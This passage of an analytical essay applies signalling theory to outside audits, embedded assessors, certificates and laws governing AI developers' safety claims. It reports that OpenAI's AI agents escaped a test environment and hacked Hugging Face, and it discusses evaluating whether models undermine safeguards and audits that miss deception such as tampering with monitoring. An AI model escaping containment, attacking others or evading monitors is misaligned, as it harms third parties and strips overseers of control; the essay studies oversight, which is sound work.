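Competing labels make this worse. Harbaugh and colleagues cite a website that tracked 363 environmental labels. Two of these, both for forest products, look alike, but an environmental group controls one and an industry-backed group controls the other. Buyers who cannot tell strict labels from easy ones can conclude only that a labelled product met the easiest standard, even if the seller chose the toughest label it qualified for. The table shows the model's results for different numbers of labels.

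| Number of labels | Rating with a label | Rating without one, if all who qualify get a label | Rating without one, if nobody gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

As the number of labels grows, having one means less, because almost every product can meet at least one standard. The meaning of having no label depends on buyers' expectations, as in Spence's model, and more labels widen the gap between the two possible ratings.

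More labels can also make it harder to know whether to expect a seller to have one. Suppose a label costs as much as a seller would gain from a rating 0.1 higher. With one label, every seller that qualifies will get it, because it would raise the seller's rating from 0.50 to 0.67 even if no other seller had it. With four labels, the first seller to get one would gain only 0.08, so a market where nobody has a label can persist. A market where every seller that qualifies has one can also persist, because a seller without one would then be rated 0.17.

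An uncertified AI developer could face the same ambiguity if many bodies offered certificates that readers could not tell apart. One reader might assume that any competent developer could get one, while another might assume that serious developers ignore them all. The first reader would judge an uncertified developer too harshly if it had no certificate for a reason the model leaves out, such as an unfinished audit.

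A label's credibility also depends on which sellers use it. In the model, a respected seller makes a label more credible for everyone who uses it. This attracts disreputable sellers, which gives respected sellers a reason to avoid the label. Microsoft and eBay displayed TRUSTe's seal on their websites, and Edelman argues that less trustworthy members later reduced its value.

Harbaugh and colleagues suggest publicising one label so that buyers expect every qualifying seller to have it. Buyers could then infer that a seller showing a different label had probably failed to meet the publicised label's standard. This can work even if another label is stricter.

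## What can outsiders infer from today's audits of AI developers?

In late 2026, the lack of an outside audit is usually weak evidence against an AI developer's safety claims. Only two companies have assessors working inside them for long periods, and both arrangements began this autumn. The lack of a check is stronger evidence when the developer could easily have had it, as with a short outside test of a model before release. How far to discount a claim depends on whether the developer could have got the check, how many others did, what it covered and whether a bad result would have become public.

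### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six employees of METR office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies.

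METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. A bad finding would probably reach the public, at least in outline, so this arrangement is riskier for a careless developer than for a careful one, which is Spence's condition for an informative signal.

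Giving METR access shows that Anthropic accepts scrutiny from an evaluator it chose, but readers must wait for METR's reports to learn whether Anthropic's claims hold up.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. If no review appeared, outsiders could not tell whether SecureBio was still working or Anthropic had refused approval.

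Other developers should lose very little credibility for lacking an arrangement like METR's. Suppose the claims of nine developers, the number the Future of Life Institute compares, start at 60% credibility. Even if the one with METR inside is certain to be careful, the credibility of the other eight should fall only to 55%, which keeps the average at 60%. The right discount is probably smaller than 5 points, because METR would struggle to send six people to every developer that asked.

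### OpenAI's four assessors

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

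| Assessor | What it examines | Terms particular to it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results | A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
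| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

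Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for assessors' right to explain limits on what they can disclose. This right lets readers distinguish an assessor that found nothing from one that could not say what it found. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, lacked this right when they examined OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

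Critics say the new programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

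Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI also approves the individual members of several teams. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The programme is therefore not evidence that OpenAI keeps its promises.

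The first assessments concern only how models behave during training and internal use, so a rival without assessors should lose little credibility on other subjects. OpenAI's use of assessors is almost no reason to doubt a competitor's claim that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. A small discount is reasonable for a competitor's claim that it would notice if its own models disobeyed it. In the example, if two of the nine developers have assessors and both are careful, we should give the other seven developers' claims a 49% chance of being true. Even that discount may be too large, because the agreements are only weeks old and a careful rival may still be negotiating its own.

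### Shorter reviews and tests before release

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text in which the model reasons before it answers. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that redactions did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

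Four of the nine developers took part, so the possible discount is much larger. If only careful developers take part, the claims of the other five deserve only 28% credibility. If METR invited the four because it already knew them, and the other five would also have accepted, credibility should stay at 60%. To choose between these figures, a reader would need to know whom METR invited and who refused.

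Another METR review came closer to checking a specific safety claim, Anthropic's argument in a risk report that its models posed little danger of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* says that METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of the report. After the original review, Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) published both versions of its review with an account of the differences. Outsiders can therefore see how the criticism changed the claim, which a certificate would not show.

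Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes external review, with sections on how reviewers are selected, the timing of reviews and the access reviewers get. Outsiders would have more reason for suspicion if Anthropic skipped a review its policy required than if a company with no such policy went without one.

Outside tests before release are the most common kind of check and the easiest to arrange. OpenAI has supported them since GPT-4. They usually cover a few abilities of one model, and the developer decides what to report about them in its model documentation. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often leave out the methods and sometimes don't name the evaluators. A document that mentions no outside tester is therefore evidence, but not proof, that there wasn't one.

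Even so, when a large developer releases a powerful model and reports no outside test, outsiders should be moderately more skeptical of its claims about that model's dangerous abilities. The developer could have arranged a test within weeks, as several rivals do. This skepticism should apply only to those claims about that model, because the same developer may have used testers for an earlier or later version, as xAI did with Grok 4 and Grok 4.20.

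### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that differ in how much an auditor could have missed. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Abilities that are hard to bring out, differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
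| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Parts of the model's inner workings, training logs, incident records, staff across the company | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
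| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware and sites, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that even well-funded experts don't know about |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. Only the level 2 audit would reveal that a company had published its favourable test results and withheld the rest.

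Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report among the first level 1 audits. METR's access inside Anthropic includes internal systems and contact with staff, which are features of level 2, but it excludes model architecture and so falls below level 3. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer in length to a level 1 audit, although Transluce's staff see more than a level 1 auditor would.

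In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 audits to become feasible within months, level 3 in early 2027 at best and level 4 in late 2027. A developer should not lose credibility for lacking an audit that nobody can yet perform. As the higher levels become available, the lack of one will become informative, and outsiders should then trust an unaudited developer's safety claims less than they do now.

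A high level of assurance about one part of a company can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor may correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well protected, even though a version for a single business customer has fewer safeguards, or the model is stored on a poorly guarded server from which thieves could copy it.

### Certificates for management systems

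ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To get a certificate, a company shows an outside certifier that it has policies, designated staff and procedures for assessing and reducing risk, and that it reviews and improves them. Companies that only use AI can also apply. The certifier does not test whether a model can write malware or help with a pathogen.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, compared the standard with nine other instruments, including laws, labels and software tools. They rated it strong on independent assurance and on covering a system's whole life. But they found that it gives buyers no clear signal and requires no evidence of a system's real-world effects, so a company could meet every requirement and still sell a product that benefits nobody.

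Many developers could obtain this certificate, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Companies and certifiers normally keep failed applications private. A large developer's lack of a certificate should therefore make its claims about management, such as "we have a documented process for assessing risk", less credible. Its claims about a model's abilities should stay about as credible as before, because the certificate doesn't test models and a careless developer with a good compliance department could pass too. If the certificate did test models, going without one would make those claims considerably less credible as well.

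### Smaller and open-weight developers

A level 1 audit might cost a small developer more than all its other safety testing. In that case, a missing audit is better evidence of a small budget than of carelessness, and readers should barely discount the developer's unverified safety claims because of it. If a small developer does get an audit, readers learn more about the company than they would from the same audit of a large one. Brundage and colleagues point out that a review of one system normally reveals little about the rest of the company, unless the company does hardly anything else.

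Open-weight developers let anyone download their models. Researchers can then, without asking permission, run a model on their own computers, train it further to remove its safeguards, and measure what it can do. Once they have had time to do this, a missing audit should barely affect belief in the developer's claims about the model's abilities, because the researchers' tests are better evidence. A missing audit still matters for claims that outsiders cannot check by downloading the model, such as those about how the developer collected the training data or protects unreleased models.

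A developer cannot take a model back after releasing its weights, so an outside check is most useful before release. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's safety work before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. If a developer with similar resources skips this step, its safety claims deserve somewhat less trust at first, though that difference should shrink as independent results come in.

### Tests that no developer can refuse

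Outsiders can also test any model the public can use, even if its developer objects. Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark is one set of such tests. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated it strong on measurement but found that it gives buyers no clear signal.

A developer cannot opt out of such a comparison or keep a bad score private, so a missing score means only that nobody has run the test yet and is no reason to trust the developer's claims less. The scores are more useful to readers than knowing that a developer invited an auditor, because a developer can welcome auditors and still have a model that does badly.

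A reader should not extend one model's score to everything its developer does, because another of the company's models may be much riskier. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. A developer could exploit this blindness if it chose which model to submit for a certificate.

Outside testers can observe how a released model behaves, but without access to the company they cannot tell whether the developer ignored a warning during training or runs a riskier model internally.

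### What the law adds

If false claims carry heavy enough penalties, outsiders can believe a claim without a certificate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

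For companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the fine is up to $1 million per violation. If the state discovered one false statement in ten, the average fine per false statement would be at most $100,000. Being believed about safety is surely worth more than that to a developer this large, so the fine alone gives listeners little reason to trust an uncertified claim. Damage to reputation is probably a stronger deterrent.

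SB 53 requires large developers to report, when they release a new frontier model, how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require an outside audit. This reporting removes some of the doubt about whether an unmentioned test took place. The act leaves out many safety claims. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

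The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models for serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code asks for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining it, and that evaluators often get little time and information.

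Developers that follow the code send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary. The Office may therefore know about an audit that the public does not, so in the EU the lack of a published audit is weaker evidence that none took place. The EU can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it misleading information, so there is much more reason to trust what a company tells the regulator than what it writes on its website.

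General consumer law may be the stronger deterrent to false public claims. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight while its agents were escaping. The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

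Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. If the state wins, false statements will cost developers far more than SB 53's $1 million. Listeners could then reasonably give more credit to uncertified claims that an accident would expose if they were false. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after outside researchers had found them. A false claim about an ability that nobody has yet misused could go undetected much longer.

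Further requirements for outside assessment are voluntary or still proposed. In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord under which each company is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

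If one of the six signatories has no evaluator, that will look more suspicious over time, because each has said it will work with one. The accord is no reason to distrust a company that never made that promise. Some members of Congress want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, and Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators.

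### The case for an independent certificate

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think existing checks fail to reward careful companies. They apply Akerlof's argument about used cars to AI and conclude that a company that spends money on safety teams and outside testing cannot charge more for doing so if buyers cannot see the difference.

Investors also have difficulty judging AI risks. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Publishing more information may even hurt a careful company, because competitors and lawyers suing it can use a documented weakness against it, while a rival that says little avoids this risk.

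One proposal is for a certificate with several tiers, awarded by a body with no ties to the AI industry. It would cover whole systems in real use, and checks would continue after release. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce. Each higher tier would require more proof that a system benefits the people it affects. The proposal's backers expect corporate buyers to drive adoption, as happened with SOC 2, a voluntary security audit that many business customers came to demand from suppliers.

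Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections to certification. To critics who doubt that the necessary measurements exist, they reply that developers already run tests and keep incident records that an outsider could verify. Other critics prefer regulation. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see certification as a complement that can move faster, and point to a Connecticut law of June 2026 that sets up a pilot for independent organisations to verify AI systems. They largely concede the third objection, that buyers may care more about price and convenience. They say a certificate will change little unless insurers, regulators and those who set procurement rules use it.

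Under their proposal, evidence of benefit could also earn a developer a high tier and make its claims about catastrophic risk look more credible without anyone having checked them. A hospital can measure within a year whether an AI system improved its patients' care, but nobody can measure from ordinary use whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon, because such an event is very rare and one case would be a disaster. Separate ratings for benefit and for each major risk would make this misplaced trust less likely.

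The lowest tier could also hurt companies that don't have it. If nearly every responsible developer can qualify, a developer without the certificate will look irresponsible, even if it is small and could not afford the process. That inference might be fair in a mature market, but it would often be wrong in the first few years.

### Reports that make silence easier to read

A public list of certified developers does not show why other developers are missing from it. Suppose that 60 of 100 developers are careful, and that auditors have approached 30 of the careful developers and 20 of the careless ones.

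| Status | Careful | Careless | Credibility of their claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to an audit | 24 | 4 | 86% |
| Declined | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Not approached | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Declined or not approached | 36 | 36 | 50% |

A reader who knows only which developers agreed to an audit should give the other developers' claims 50% credibility. That is too high for developers that declined and too low for those that were never asked. Separate labels for "declined" and "not assessed" would correct both errors. A "failed" label would also let readers distinguish developers with bad results from those still waiting for a result.

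Developers may not agree to publish audit failures, and some would avoid audits if publication were mandatory. A register of started and finished audits would not require them to publish failures. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker showing each company's policies, the laws that apply to it, its lead auditor and recent conclusions. That body could add audit start dates and refusals.

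Brundage and colleagues also want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The refusal would then count against the company in the audit report, so outsiders would not have to guess what it meant.

An audit report should state which risks and systems the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and why, and how much assurance the work provides. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its access at OpenAI is a partial version of this. A short label, such as "cyberattack ability only, one model, level 1", could summarize the main points. Readers would then be less likely to assume the result also applies to biological risks, and they could see that a rival without the label is missing evidence on only one subject.

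An audit can also become outdated within days because developers change their models, filters and tools so often. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a certificate specify the version and settings it covers and expire when they change substantially. METR specified a four-week period for its joint assessment for similar reasons. But a company that improves its model every month might then spend much of the year without a valid certificate, while one that updates less often looks continuously safe. A mark such as "expired after an update, review under way" would prevent readers from mistaking an expired certificate for a failed audit.

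Insurers, regulators and large customers would benefit most from these details. Ordinary readers may ignore them, as the players in Jin and colleagues' game hardly responded to statistics about who had stayed silent. A "not assessed" label beside a developer's name may help the general public more than a detailed register. The experiments on AI labels did not compare such a label with a blank space, and it could backfire if people read it as a warning.
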